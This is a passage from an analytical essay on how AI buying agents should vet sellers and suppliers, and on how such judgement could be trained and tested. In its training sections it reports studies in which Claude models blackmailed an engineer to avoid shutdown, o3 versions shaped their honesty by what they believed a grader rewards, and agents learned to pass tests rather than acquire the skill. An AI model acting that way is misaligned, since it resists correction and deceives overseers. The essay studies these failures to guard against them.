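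Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had one model in one run and the other in a comparable run, 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people can't tell a poor bargain from a good one after seeing both, they probably won't notice that an agent skipped its checks until a deal goes wrong.

*Project Deal* offers little evidence about fraud, because the traders were colleagues who met to exchange the goods and Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial. But it shows some honest mistakes by agents. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a dog, claimed to have just moved into a new home. A buyer's agent shouldn't assume that another agent's statements are true just because that agent's principal is honest.

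### What the tests leave out

Few of these experiments vary whether an institution has already checked the counterparty. *ScamWorld* comes closest on the agent's side. When Wu and colleagues removed fake reviews, seals and staff pages from some scam sites, the deception rate rose by five percentage points, which could be chance. Because the seals were fake, the result doesn't show how an agent responds to a real check.

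For the first 30 days, the platform in *BazaarBench* blocked listings that failed an inventory check, and then it stopped. The researchers did not compare the same agents with and without the block, so it is still unknown whether an agent that learns that the bank has matched the name on an account will sensibly check less, stop checking altogether, or check as much as before.

These tests don't cover long commitments either. The market in *BazaarBench* ran for at most 37 days, and its agents made individual sales. None of the tests included a partnership, where one side may prove unreliable only after months of shared work. No agent in any of them had to look up a company's directors, ask for references, or negotiate payment on delivery, which are the obvious steps in case C.

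The tests also include few honest strangers. *ScamWorld* has about seven scam sites for every honest one, whereas most shops that an agent visits are honest. A model that raised no false alarms on 53 honest sites could still have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The results don't separate established businesses from newcomers, which have the most to lose from suspicious agents.

Finally, most of the scoring gives agents little credit for asking the user. *ScamWorld* fails an agent that pauses on an honest site to consult the user. On a scam site, it also fails an agent that pauses, unless the agent warns the user that something looks wrong. In case B, the agent should briefly ask the owner about the new bank details, but an agent trained to score well on such a test might learn not to.

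## What policy should an agent follow in a given case?

Whether the agent in case B should stop and ask the owner depends on its general policy for unfamiliar parties and changed details. It could rely on institutional checks unless the owner says otherwise, vet everyone, vet in proportion to risk, or rely on institutional checks by default but stop when it sees a red flag.

### Four policies

Nobody seems to have defended complete reliance on institutions in print, but someone could make a good case for it. A bank, unlike an agent, can see where an account's money goes. A further check by the agent after the bank's own may catch little extra fraud and still turn away honest sellers. A principal who wants more checking can ask for it. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that agents on the open internet deal only through infrastructure the organisation trusts, though they add that this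 doesn't show that the counterparty is trustworthy.

Institutions don't check everything a buyer needs to know. In case B, both banks can do their jobs properly without anyone asking the supplier whether it has changed banks. The owner can guard against well-known frauds by telling the agent, for example, to confirm new bank details, but can't give instructions about frauds they have never heard of. An agent may also assume that something has been checked because it is listed. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents, where the share of tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in about a year. An agent that picks a tool from a public directory may be relying on something no human has reviewed.

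Reid and colleagues also want agents in open environments to treat every counterparty as untrusted. They cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a liar among them. Agents playing the liar won 70% of the games, although the odds are roughly even among competent human players. Treating a seller as untrusted only means not taking its word or following its instructions. Investigating every seller goes much further, and the arguments for doing so are again a reconstruction. One is fairness, since an agent that vets only some sellers may single out those with foreign names.

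Vetting everyone is expensive, not least for the honest sellers it wrongly flags, and a $0.007 purchase is too small to cover the cost of any research. An agent could use a tiny check for a tiny purchase, but it would then already be vetting in proportion to risk.

Proportionate vetting has the most support. Banks' risk-based approach is one version of it. Another, which Reid and colleagues recommend for agents, is a written policy that states which counterparties an agent may deal with, at what stakes, after how much verification, and when it must withdraw. The agent must estimate the risk before it investigates, though, and may guess from a company's age, its country or the quality of its English. It can mostly avoid such guesses by starting from facts it already has, such as the size of the payment and whether anyone can reverse it. It would then give a £24,000 contract the same scrutiny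 whether the supplier was in Leeds or Lagos.

Stopping only at red flags is close to how the law treats ordinary buyers, who needn't investigate everyone but may suffer for ignoring an obvious warning. As a policy for agents, it is mostly a reconstruction. Following it takes little effort, because most deals raise no flags. But agents in tests often described a warning sign and then paid anyway. To address this, the principal can have ordinary code stop the payment when certain flags appear, such as new bank details or a request to pay a private individual. A careful fraudster who raises no flags is harder to deal with, and the only remedy is to look something up anyway when enough money is at stake.

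The four policies give different answers in the three cases:

| Policy | A: data service | B: changed bank details | C: new supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on institutions | Pay | Pay if the bank's name check finds a match | Sign, since the company has registered and has a bank account |
| Vet everyone | Research the service, at more than the price of the data | Confirm the new details | Investigate the company |
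| Vet in proportion to risk | Pay, and review after many requests | Confirm the new details | Investigate, and try to avoid paying in advance |
| Stop at red flags | Pay | Stop and ask | Sign, unless something looks wrong |

A sensible agent would check every deal for a short, fixed list of red flags and stop if it found one. Otherwise, it would investigate further in proportion to how much the principal could lose and not recover.

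### Should the agent protect anyone else?

These policies all protect the principal, but a deal that is safe for the principal can still help someone harm others. Suppose the packaging company in case C agrees to take payment on delivery, and the agent then finds three businesses complaining online that they paid the company deposits and received nothing. Payment on delivery keeps the owner's money fairly safe, but a year of regular orders would make the company look respectable to the next business it asks for a deposit.

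*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) discusses this kind of choice as one between "obedient" and "ethical" AI. In one example, an AI that manages logistics for a multinational notices suspicious orders for DNA samples and lab equipment, all going to one address. The buyer belongs to a doomsday cult and wants to make a bioweapon. An AI trained only to do its job does nothing, whereas one trained to be a good citizen contacts the authorities. MacAskill and Davidson claim only that the choice matters a great deal, not that the AI should do the ethical thing.

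Forethought's essay *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI should do more than refuse to cause harm. It should sometimes act to benefit people other than the user, even when this is slightly worse for the user. One of the essay's human examples is a contractor who points out that a design could endanger the public.

Forethought acknowledges that AI companies might use such behaviour to impose their own values, and says the behaviour should therefore be uncontroversial and public. Because an AI with a broad goal of improving the world might seek power to achieve it, Forethought would train narrower habits, such as flagging large risks, and rank them below rules against deception and lawbreaking. It concedes that good intentions would also make misbehaviour harder to diagnose. Similarly, if a purchasing agent cancelled an order to protect strangers, its owner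 couldn't easily tell whether it had judged well or been misled by complaints a rival had planted.

OpenAI takes a narrower view in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

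The October revision seems somewhat closer to Forethought's position. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a case, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

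But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In the packaging company's case, the current Spec seems to mean that the agent should tell the owner about the complaints and let the owner decide. Under Forethought's approach, the agent might also openly recommend a supplier that costs £20 a month more, for the sake of other businesses.

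Competition may limit how far developers go. MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the argument that market pressure will favour AI that simply serves its users, but they reply that this pressure still allows behaviour that has little downside for users. Few owners would change agents over a sentence about three complaints, though they might well do so if their agent kept cancelling lawful orders.

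An agent can settle much of the dispute by asking who would bear the loss. Owners can accept risks to their own money. According to Mowshowitz, in October OpenAI made controlling an action's side effects a user-level principle, which means users can explicitly override it. But an owner can't accept a risk on a stranger's behalf, so the agent shouldn't follow an instruction to evade sanctions or help hide a fraud. If a deal is lawful but might hurt others, the agent should tell the owner plainly what it has found and then follow the owner's decision, unless the evidence is so strong that an honest human buyer would refuse to place the order.

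### Limits on vetting

Vetting a company usually means looking up the people who run it. UK and EU data-protection law covers information about company directors and lets businesses collect only what they need for their purpose. The director's other companies are relevant in case C, but the director's divorce isn't, even if the details are online. Information about crimes has extra protection, which in the UK extends to allegations. A business therefore needs a specific legal justification to keep a note that a named director is "probably a fraudster".

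The agent has to protect its principal's privacy too. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) explains that under the new Spec, if a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, ChatGPT must not mention a pregnancy the user confided in another conversation. Likewise, a buyer's agent shouldn't tell the packaging company that the owner is short of cash, even if that is why the buyer wants to pay on delivery.

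An agent also should not lie to get information. In 2006 investigators trying to trace a leak for Hewlett-Packard impersonated board members and journalists to obtain their phone records. The company paid $14.5 million to settle the resulting case with California. An agent could easily do something similar on a small scale, such as posing as the packaging company's accountant to get details from its bank. The agent should use only public records, information the company volunteers, and answers to questions it asks openly on the principal's behalf.

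Informal vetting can also shut out honest people. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Edelman, Luca and Svirsky sent booking requests to about 6,400 Airbnb listings. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. Those hosts made separate decisions, but if a single model buys for a million businesses, a slight bias against new or foreign firms could close most of a market to them.

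OpenAI (2025) promised in an earlier version of the Spec not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Mowshowitz reports that the October version leaves this and the other red lines unchanged. The sentence containing that phrase also mentions manipulation and civic participation, so OpenAI probably wasn't thinking of suppliers, but agents that all reject the same firms would also be excluding people at scale.

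Agents can reduce this problem by distinguishing between finding something bad and finding nothing. Some countries charge for company records or don't put them online, so a search for an honest foreign firm may find nothing. The agent should ask the firm for a copy of its registration before counting the missing record against it.

An agent needs much stronger evidence to accuse a party of fraud than to decline to deal with it. A flag from the check in case B meant only about a 29% chance of fraud, so if agents reported every such flag to the police or a shared database, about 71% of the accusations would be false. OpenAI's 2025 Spec lists sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person among the errors a model might make. A false accusation of fraud can also be defamatory, and the principal might have to pay damages.

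Several complaints may not be much stronger evidence than one. The three businesses complaining about the packaging company could all be the same competitor. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

An agent should therefore normally take its suspicions to the principal, who can decide whether to report them. The bioweapon example is harder, because even a 29% chance of being right would justify a report and the principal might not read the message in time. Reasonable people disagree about whether an AI should ever contact the authorities on its own. A company that uses agents can avoid much of the problem by naming someone in advance to receive such warnings at any hour.

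### How bank staff, notaries and purchasing officers divide the work

UK banks already work this way. A cashier who suspects money laundering must tell the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to report it to the National Crime Agency. The cashier doesn't have to prove the suspicion and shouldn't investigate the customer's private life. If a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to contact the customer or someone else, it can also delay a payment by up to 72 hours longer than usual, instead of paying right away or refusing permanently.

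An agent should tell its owner exactly what was checked. "The bank matched the name on the account" is much more informative than "verified". Notaries' duties vary by country, but different systems can work because people can find out what a notary's seal covers. In the US, a notary public checks who is signing a document and whether they are signing willingly, but not whether its contents are true. A German notary finds out what both parties want, explains the legal consequences, and must refuse to take part if the deal clearly has an unlawful or dishonest purpose.

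Purchasing officers must judge whether a firm can deliver, which neither a cashier nor a notary normally does. US federal officers must determine that a supplier is "responsible", meaning among other things that it has enough money, a satisfactory record and integrity. But the rules have long barred them from finding a firm responsible or not responsible solely because it lacks a relevant track record. An officer who rejects a small business as not responsible must refer the case to the Small Business Administration, which can certify that the firm is able to do the job.

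The UK's Procurement Act 2023 stops public bodies from requiring audited accounts from firms with no legal duty to be audited. A private business can be choosier than a government, but this rule shows that a buyer can be careful with public money without refusing every new company.

Many organisations also prevent the employee who chooses a supplier from entering its bank details or approving the payment. An agent that does all three removes that protection. Even a principal who trusts the agent's judgement should therefore leave the power to add new payees with the owner or with another system that the agent can't control.

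### A procedure

An agent can combine these practices into a short procedure. It should begin by confirming that the law and its mandate allow the deal, because a good price can't justify paying a sanctioned company or exceeding a limit. Then it should:

1. **Find out what others have checked, who did it and for what purpose.** If the agent can't tell whether a check took place, it should assume that it didn't. OpenAI points out that a model rarely knows what safeguards exist outside it, so principals should tell their agents about them, for example that the company card allows chargebacks.
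2. **Look at what only the agent can see.** This includes the original order, earlier emails, past payments and the principal's instructions. Reading them costs almost nothing and tells no outsider anything.
3. **Work out what is at stake and what is reversible.** The agent should count what the principal would lose after any refund, and consider whether anyone else could be hurt.
4. **Choose the mildest response that deals with the remaining doubt.**

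| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Proceed | The possible loss is small or recoverable, and there is no red flag |
| Check | An affordable check could change the decision |
| Limit exposure | No check can settle the doubt, but escrow, a small first order or payment on delivery would make a mistake cheap |
| Escalate | The mandate is unclear, a red flag remains after checking, or the commitment is too large for the agent to make alone |
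| Decline | The deal is illegal, the evidence of fraud is strong, or a risky payment can't wait and nobody is available to approve it |

OpenAI's guidance on side effects supports the preference for mild responses. It favours reversible, proportionate actions and few bad surprises, balanced against finishing the task quickly. An agent may overlook the option of limiting exposure if the task looks like a choice between paying and refusing. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note, recommends helping users see alternatives when they have framed a decision as having only two options.

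The note is also a good guide to escalation. An AI adviser should raise concerns openly, set the threshold for raising them according to the stakes, and leave the decision to the user. In case B the agent might write, "This invoice has new bank details. The name matches, but I haven't been able to confirm the change with the supplier. Shall I wait?" The owner can answer that in a few seconds, but an owner who gets forty such messages a day will soon approve them without reading them. The agent should therefore save them for doubts it can't resolve itself.

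More capable agents will need less help with these judgements, but the principal can still require them to ask for it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something designers can choose separately from capability, so they can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. A principal could let the agent reorder supplies freely but require approval for every new payee.

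The agent also shouldn't try to get around a refusal. According to Mowshowitz, the October Spec has a new note against evading restrictions through delegation or indirect action. For example, if the bank blocks a card payment as suspicious, the agent shouldn't pay the same seller in stablecoins or ask another agent to make the payment.

### The three cases

In Case A, the agent should pay the $0.007 per request without researching the service. It should also set a spending limit, such as $5 (about 700 requests), and check that the data looks plausible as it arrives.

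The data could do more damage than the payment. Reid and colleagues recommend treating whatever a remote tool returns as untrusted, and removing or isolating anything that looks like an instruction. Wrong data can also be expensive. If the developer's software will use a price from the service to place a £5,000 order, the agent should check it against the price from a second service, which costs another fraction of a cent.

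People could reasonably differ over when the agent should involve the developer. A cautious developer might want a message once spending reaches $5, while another might not want one before $100. The right limit depends mostly on how much each developer values their own time, so the agent should follow whatever limit the developer sets.

**Case B.** The agent should hold the £900 and contact the supplier using a phone number or address it had before the invoice arrived. The invoice is evidence of what somebody wants, but the agent isn't obliged to follow it. Under the 2025 Spec, instructions in quoted text or a tool's output have no authority unless someone entitled to give instructions has delegated it. Mowshowitz finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

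If the supplier says it hasn't changed banks, the agent should refuse to pay the new account and tell the owner at once. If nobody answers by the due date, the agent should keep waiting, because a late fee is much smaller than £900.

The right policy is less clear if the supplier confirms the change. Some owners would want the agent to pay without asking them, since it has made the check they would have made. Others would want to approve every new account. The agent should ask this time, because the owner has never said whether it may pay new accounts, and asking may make a refund easier to get if the confirmation was false. The owner can then set a rule for next time.

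Some owners might prefer to pay the old account. If the supplier moved through the UK's Current Account Switch Service, the service will redirect payments to the new account for at least three years, and a payment to a closed account would normally come back. But the supplier may have a good reason to avoid the old account, so the agent should suggest paying it only as an option and let the owner decide.

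**Case C.** The agent should investigate and negotiate but let the owner decide whether to commit the £24,000. It should look up the company and its directors, search the sanctions lists, ask who owns the company, and request a sample and a reference. The company could still fail even if these checks find nothing bad, so the agent should also ask for payment on delivery or a one-month trial.

Suppose the company will deliver the first month's boxes before payment if the owner pays an extra 3%, or £60. The offer is worth accepting if the owner thinks there is more than a 3% chance that the company would take the £2,000 and disappear. Paying the extra £60 every month would cost £720 over the year, so the owner might reasonably stop paying it once the company has delivered a few times.

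Some owners would still choose an established rival at £2,200 a month, because running out of boxes in December would cost them far more than £200. Others would take the cheaper quote and keep some spare boxes. The agent should set out both options and shouldn't drop the new company because of its age. People could also disagree about whether the agent may sign a one-month trial itself, but that seems reasonable if the company has agreed to payment on delivery and the owner has already approved a budget.

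The three complaints about missing orders would change the recommendation. The agent should show them to the owner and ask the company for its side. If the agent finds no evidence beyond these posts and the owner still wants the boxes, it should place the order on the safer terms. If it finds court judgments showing that the company took deposits for orders it never meant to fill, the agent should refuse to order from the company, as an honest purchasing manager would.

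## How can this judgement be trained and tested?

A developer could put the whole procedure in the agent's instructions. This takes little effort and would probably help, since a one-sentence warning prevented most of the scams that otherwise succeeded in the test by Wu and colleagues. But a developer can't anticipate every fraud, and the agent still has to judge how much checking a particular deal deserves. Developers usually teach a model that kind of judgement by training it on examples or rewarding good decisions.

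No published work appears to train an agent to decide how thoroughly to vet a counterparty. The closest study trains a model to spot deceptive buttons on web pages, so most of the evidence must come from related skills.

### What should training reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent that earns a point for every invoice it pays learns to pay them all, while one that only loses points for paying fraudsters learns to refuse every payment, since that avoids any penalty.

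A better score adds up everything the principal loses, in pounds, and rewards the agent for keeping the total low:

cost = unrecovered losses + value of honest deals lost + cost of checks + cost of escalations

The grader can charge £5 for the owner's time on every escalation, without having to decide which ones were needless. An escalation that changes nothing then costs £5, which is far less than the amount saved by one that stops a £900 fraud.

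In this example, which uses the same invented numbers as before, ten of 1,000 invoices like the one in case B are fraudulent. Refusing an honest invoice costs £100, and asking the owner leads to a £5 phone call to the supplier.

| Policy | Invoices paid, on average | Frauds paid, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everything | 1,000 | 10 | £9,000 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | £99,000 |
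| Ask the owner about everything | 990.5 | 0.5 | £5,450 |
| Run the check, and ask the owner if it raises a flag | 992.4 | 2.4 | £2,309 |

Rewarding an agent for completed payments favours the first policy. Penalising it only for fraud favours the second, which is by far the most expensive. The last policy does best only when the agent is scored on total cost.

The mix of training cases matters as much as the score. When only one invoice in a hundred is fraudulent, skipping the check nearly always looks right, so a developer may want to add more frauds to the training set. If half the training invoices were fraudulent, however, the agent would do best in training by refusing every flagged invoice and asking the owner about all the rest. On the real mix, that policy would cost £6,941 per 1,000 invoices, three times as much as the best policy in the table. The developer can correct for this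 by giving each training fraud 1/99 of the weight of an honest invoice.

A different drawback of training on real payments is that nobody finds out whether a refused payment was honest. Lenders and payment companies estimate these missing outcomes with a technique called reject inference. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to fraud detection in a large e-commerce payment system and uses a language model to design the reward. The language model receives a table of actual fraud rates by payment method and type of buyer, so it doesn't have to guess them. The system protects the payment company, not the buyer, but a buyer's agent would also need realistic fraud rates. A simulation has no missing outcomes, because the developer knows whether each seller is honest, including those the agent turned away.

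### Learning from examples

The simplest method is to train the agent to imitate good decisions. A developer collects several thousand cases, has experienced buyers or a stronger model write out how they would handle each one, and discards the poor answers before training. This can teach an agent how to word a short question to its owner. But if every example with new bank details ends in a phone call, the agent may learn to phone even when the invoice is for only 70p.

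Training can also score a model's decisions and penalise some mistakes more than others. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained an evaluator that sees a screenshot, the user's task and the place where a web agent wants to click, then approves or rejects the click. The penalty for approving a deceptive click was weighted ten times as heavily as the penalty for rejecting a legitimate one. The evaluator approved about 10% of deceptive clicks, compared with 28% when the researchers removed the weights.

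The finished system also gives the evaluator written lessons from its earlier mistakes. One web agent, UI-TARS, clicked on something deceptive in 23.5% of tasks without the system and 1.5% with it, and its task completion rate rose from 43.5% to 58%. A smaller evaluator reduced deceptive clicks to zero but lowered the completion rate to 35.5%, so a developer who looked only at deceptive clicks would have chosen the worse system.

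A ratio of ten to one is close to the ratio of losses in case B. But a fixed ratio treats a 50p trap like a £5,000 one, so a score in pounds is better for payments. Rewards in the experiment were also proportional to the evaluator's stated confidence, so the evaluator would maximise them by stating either near-total confidence or almost none. An agent that has to weigh a 29% chance of fraud needs a score that is best on average when it states 29%, which penalising the square of the error provides.

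### Practice in simulated markets

An agent can also learn by dealing with simulated sellers. In each round, the developer creates an honest or dishonest seller, gives the agent a budget and some checks it can pay for, lets it negotiate, and then works out what the decision cost the principal. The simulation can run a year-long contract in minutes.

An agent may not learn when checks are worthwhile even if each one reduces its reward. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, read data files whose format it didn't know. It could test the format first or try its code immediately, and each step reduced its reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always tested first, even when a failed attempt would have reduced its reward less than a test would.

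The model did adapt to the penalties when a separate predictor gave it the probability of each format. In a simpler game, it had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could look inside before choosing, at a penalty. It followed the best strategy in 23% of games without the odds and 94% with them. On the data files, though, adding the odds to training raised the average reward by only 3.5%.

Ding and colleagues did not study fraud, but their result suggests that it is better to tell a purchasing agent the estimated fraud rate, the refund terms and the price of each check than to expect it to infer them. A payment company could supply fraud rates for common kinds of payment, but nobody has them for a new kind of scam, so the agent would sometimes have to use a rough guess.

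The other participants in a market also affect what an agent learns. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained language-model agents to trade an asset or set prices. The agents learned behaviour that their training rivals rewarded, but only if they readily tried it. Some acquired habits, some learned to avoid punishment, and others learned to punish rivals. Prices and profits alone couldn't always show which of these an agent had learned. Similarly, a buyer's agent that practised only with dishonest sellers who revealed their dishonesty when questioned could learn that asking a question is enough to vet a seller.

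More convincing sellers are cheap to produce. For *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) asked ten models to play a seller who offers free garden furniture and wants a delivery fee in advance. The instructions never used the word "scam". The same model played the buyer in each conversation, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200. The experiment cost at most $18.

One type of buyer, which Squire calls "guarded", would pay only after seeing signs of a real, findable person. It paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, compared with 87–92% for the other types. But one model, Kimi K3, gave the guarded buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. The test didn't allow the buyer to call the number. A training market should allow it, and should reward the agent for what the call reveals rather than for asking for the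 number.

### Teaching the reasons

The third method explains the reasons for a policy and relies on the model to apply them to new cases. The best evidence for it concerns a very different kind of behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models, which had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

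The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they trained it on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

They then trained the model on a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked as well as a set 28 times larger in which the AI faced the dilemma itself, and the model also did better on a broader set of audits. In another experiment, a model was trained on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. On a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

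For vetting, the equivalent would be conversations in which a café owner asks whether to trust a four-month-old supplier. The model would explain that a bank account is little evidence that the company can deliver, and that paying on delivery would make the question less important. The developer would then test whether the same model behaves sensibly when it has its own wallet. The quality of the advice would matter a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better.

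Blackmail is wrong whatever the stakes, but whether a £5 vetting check is worth making depends on them. An agent can learn from an explanation that the size of the possible loss matters, but it needs numbers, either from practice or in its instructions, to learn that the check in case B becomes worthwhile at about £870. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching principles together with demonstrations seemed to work best, and the same combination is probably the most promising for vetting.

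### Does the training carry over?

An agent that handles changed bank details well may still mishandle a new supplier. Training on scenarios very similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with newer methods. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

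Explanations may help a model learn broader lessons from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before training them on examples of it. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents came first. So from the same example of an agent phoning a supplier, one model might learn to phone about new bank details, and another to confirm changes through a channel the sender doesn't control.

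Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design training methods for ten known alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

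Those ten failures already had good public benchmarks, but vetting has none. Developers could probably make progress quickly if they had a reliable test of vetting, but working from a poor test would quickly produce agents that are good at passing the test rather than at vetting.

### What can go wrong

An agent may learn to recognise a test's scams by features that real scams lack. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, 817 of the 1,700 correct stops came before the decisive evidence had appeared on the screen. Some of those agents may have had good reasons for suspicion. But a score based only on the final verdict gives a lucky guess the same credit as careful reading, and training on it would reinforce both.

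An agent can learn to identify dishonest sellers by features that should be irrelevant. Srivastava and Paul have a good safeguard against this. They trained a simple classifier on such features, including session length and the number of payments, and confirmed that it couldn't pick out any type of fraud. A developer could do the same with the layout of sellers' websites, the length of their messages and their company names. If the classifier can tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, the agent can use the same features to do so.

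An agent may also learn to please its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. One copy of each version read invented documents saying that its grader preferred one style of code and that its users or developers preferred the opposite. A second copy read documents with these preferences swapped. Copies from later in training followed the grader's supposed preference more often.

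The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise, and this effect was much stronger in a late version than in an early one.

A purchasing agent trained this way might run checks because it expects a grader to count them, and stop when it believes nobody is grading. It might also run useless checks that look diligent. A good test score would be only weak evidence that it does neither. A developer could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training two copies of the agent, teaching one that the grader prefers many checks and owners prefer few, and the other the reverse. If the copies then vet very differently, each in line with what it was taught about the grader, more training with the same grader may not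 fix the problem.

Fraudsters can learn from the agent as well. If the model's weights are public, as Kimi K3's are, a fraudster can rehearse a story in private before using it on many buyers. At the prices in Squire's experiment, 10,000 practice conversations would cost about $150. Developers can make rehearsal less useful by training the agent against sellers who adapt, and by favouring checks that a fraudster can't pass with a better story, such as calling the phone number on a two-year-old invoice.

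Safeguards that only look safe are another danger. Squire's "cautious" buyer disliked paying in advance, but it did so in 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, almost always after the seller offered to take half the fee now and half on delivery. The furniture was never going to arrive, so the buyer still lost half the fee. Payment entirely on delivery was much safer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro agreed to it in 85 of their 90 conversations with the guarded buyer. An agent scored on the money actually lost should learn the difference between partial and full payment on delivery, but one credited for negotiating better terms may not.

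Too much distrust can also cause losses. One of Squire's buyers received a genuine warning that the deal was a scam and dismissed it as a prompt injection. Agents should refuse instructions from strangers but still consider the information in their messages.

### A concrete test

A test of vetting should measure whether an agent checks more when checking is more useful. It could start with twenty stories, some about payments and others about contracts. Each story needs an honest and a dishonest version that look identical until the agent runs a check. In the dishonest version of case B, for example, the supplier answers its old phone number and says it hasn't changed banks.

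The test would then change four other things independently:

| What changes | What a sensible agent does | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The possible loss is £9, £900 or £9,000 | Spends more on checks as the loss grows | Using one routine for every deal |
| The payment is refundable or final | Spends less if a refund is likely | Ignoring who bears the loss |
| There is a red flag or none | Looks into the flag before paying | Mentioning the flag and paying anyway |
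| A bank check is relevant, irrelevant, forged or absent | Spends less only after a relevant, genuine check | Trusting anything that says "verified" |

In case B, a relevant check would be a bank's confirmation that the account belongs to the supplier. A certificate for the supplier's website would be genuine but irrelevant, because it covers only the web address. A forgery might be a letter on the bank's letterhead, attached to the invoice, saying the bank has approved the new account. The agent should be able to expose it by asking the bank.

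These combinations give 96 versions of each story, or 1,920 runs in all. Each combination would have only twenty runs, too few for a precise result. But the effect of, say, making a payment refundable could be estimated by comparing 960 runs with 960 others, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points if the runs are independent. Runs of the same story are not fully independent, so a larger test should add stories before it adds repetitions.

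The audit in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* copies a simulated market and forces one agent in the copy to act differently. Both versions use the same random seeds, so that chance doesn't obscure the response to that change. A vetting test could similarly run the same negotiation twice and change only the bank's check.

Test designers need to set the price of a check carefully, because at some prices the bank's screening shouldn't change what the agent does. If the check in case B costs 1p, the agent should run it whether or not the bank has already stopped 70% of frauds. If it costs £2.50, the agent should run it only if the bank hasn't already stopped them. Only the £2.50 check therefore shows whether the agent takes the bank into account.

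The grader should score the agent's recorded actions, because agents often voice a concern and then pay anyway. For each condition, it would report the total cost to the principal and the amount the agent spent on checks. Half the sellers in this design are dishonest, far more than in ordinary trade, so the total cost has to give frauds much less weight. Each run should start with no memory of the others, or the agent will learn that half of all sellers cheat.

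Tests involving contracts should give the agent more options than paying or refusing. In a version of case C, the agent could search the company registry, ask for a reference, propose a one-month trial or ask to pay on delivery, while another model plays the packaging company. The simulation would then play out the year. Some companies should fail without having lied, since an agent that looks only for lies will miss a supplier that is running out of cash. A few frauds should be impossible to detect in advance, like the secretly downgraded service that Srivastava and Paul use as a control, because an agent that seems to detect them has probably found a flaw in the test.

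The test should also include many honest sellers the agent doesn't know. To show with 95% confidence that the agent wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of such sellers, a tester needs to try it on about 300 different ones without a single wrong rejection. Many of these sellers should be new, foreign or badly presented companies.

People should take the same test as agents, with the same tools, and the time they spend should count against their scores. Wu and colleagues had no human baseline, so we can't tell from their results whether a person would have done better on the same websites. The difference could be large, since Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which deceptive web designs misled agents 70% of the time and people 31% of the time. The people tested should include both small-business owners and professional buyers. If the professional buyers disagree about a case, more than one answer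 to it should be accepted.

Finally, someone other than the developer should hold back some of the stories and replace them regularly. Otherwise the agent may just learn the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems partly to have done with the blackmail scenarios.

### Training or outside limits?

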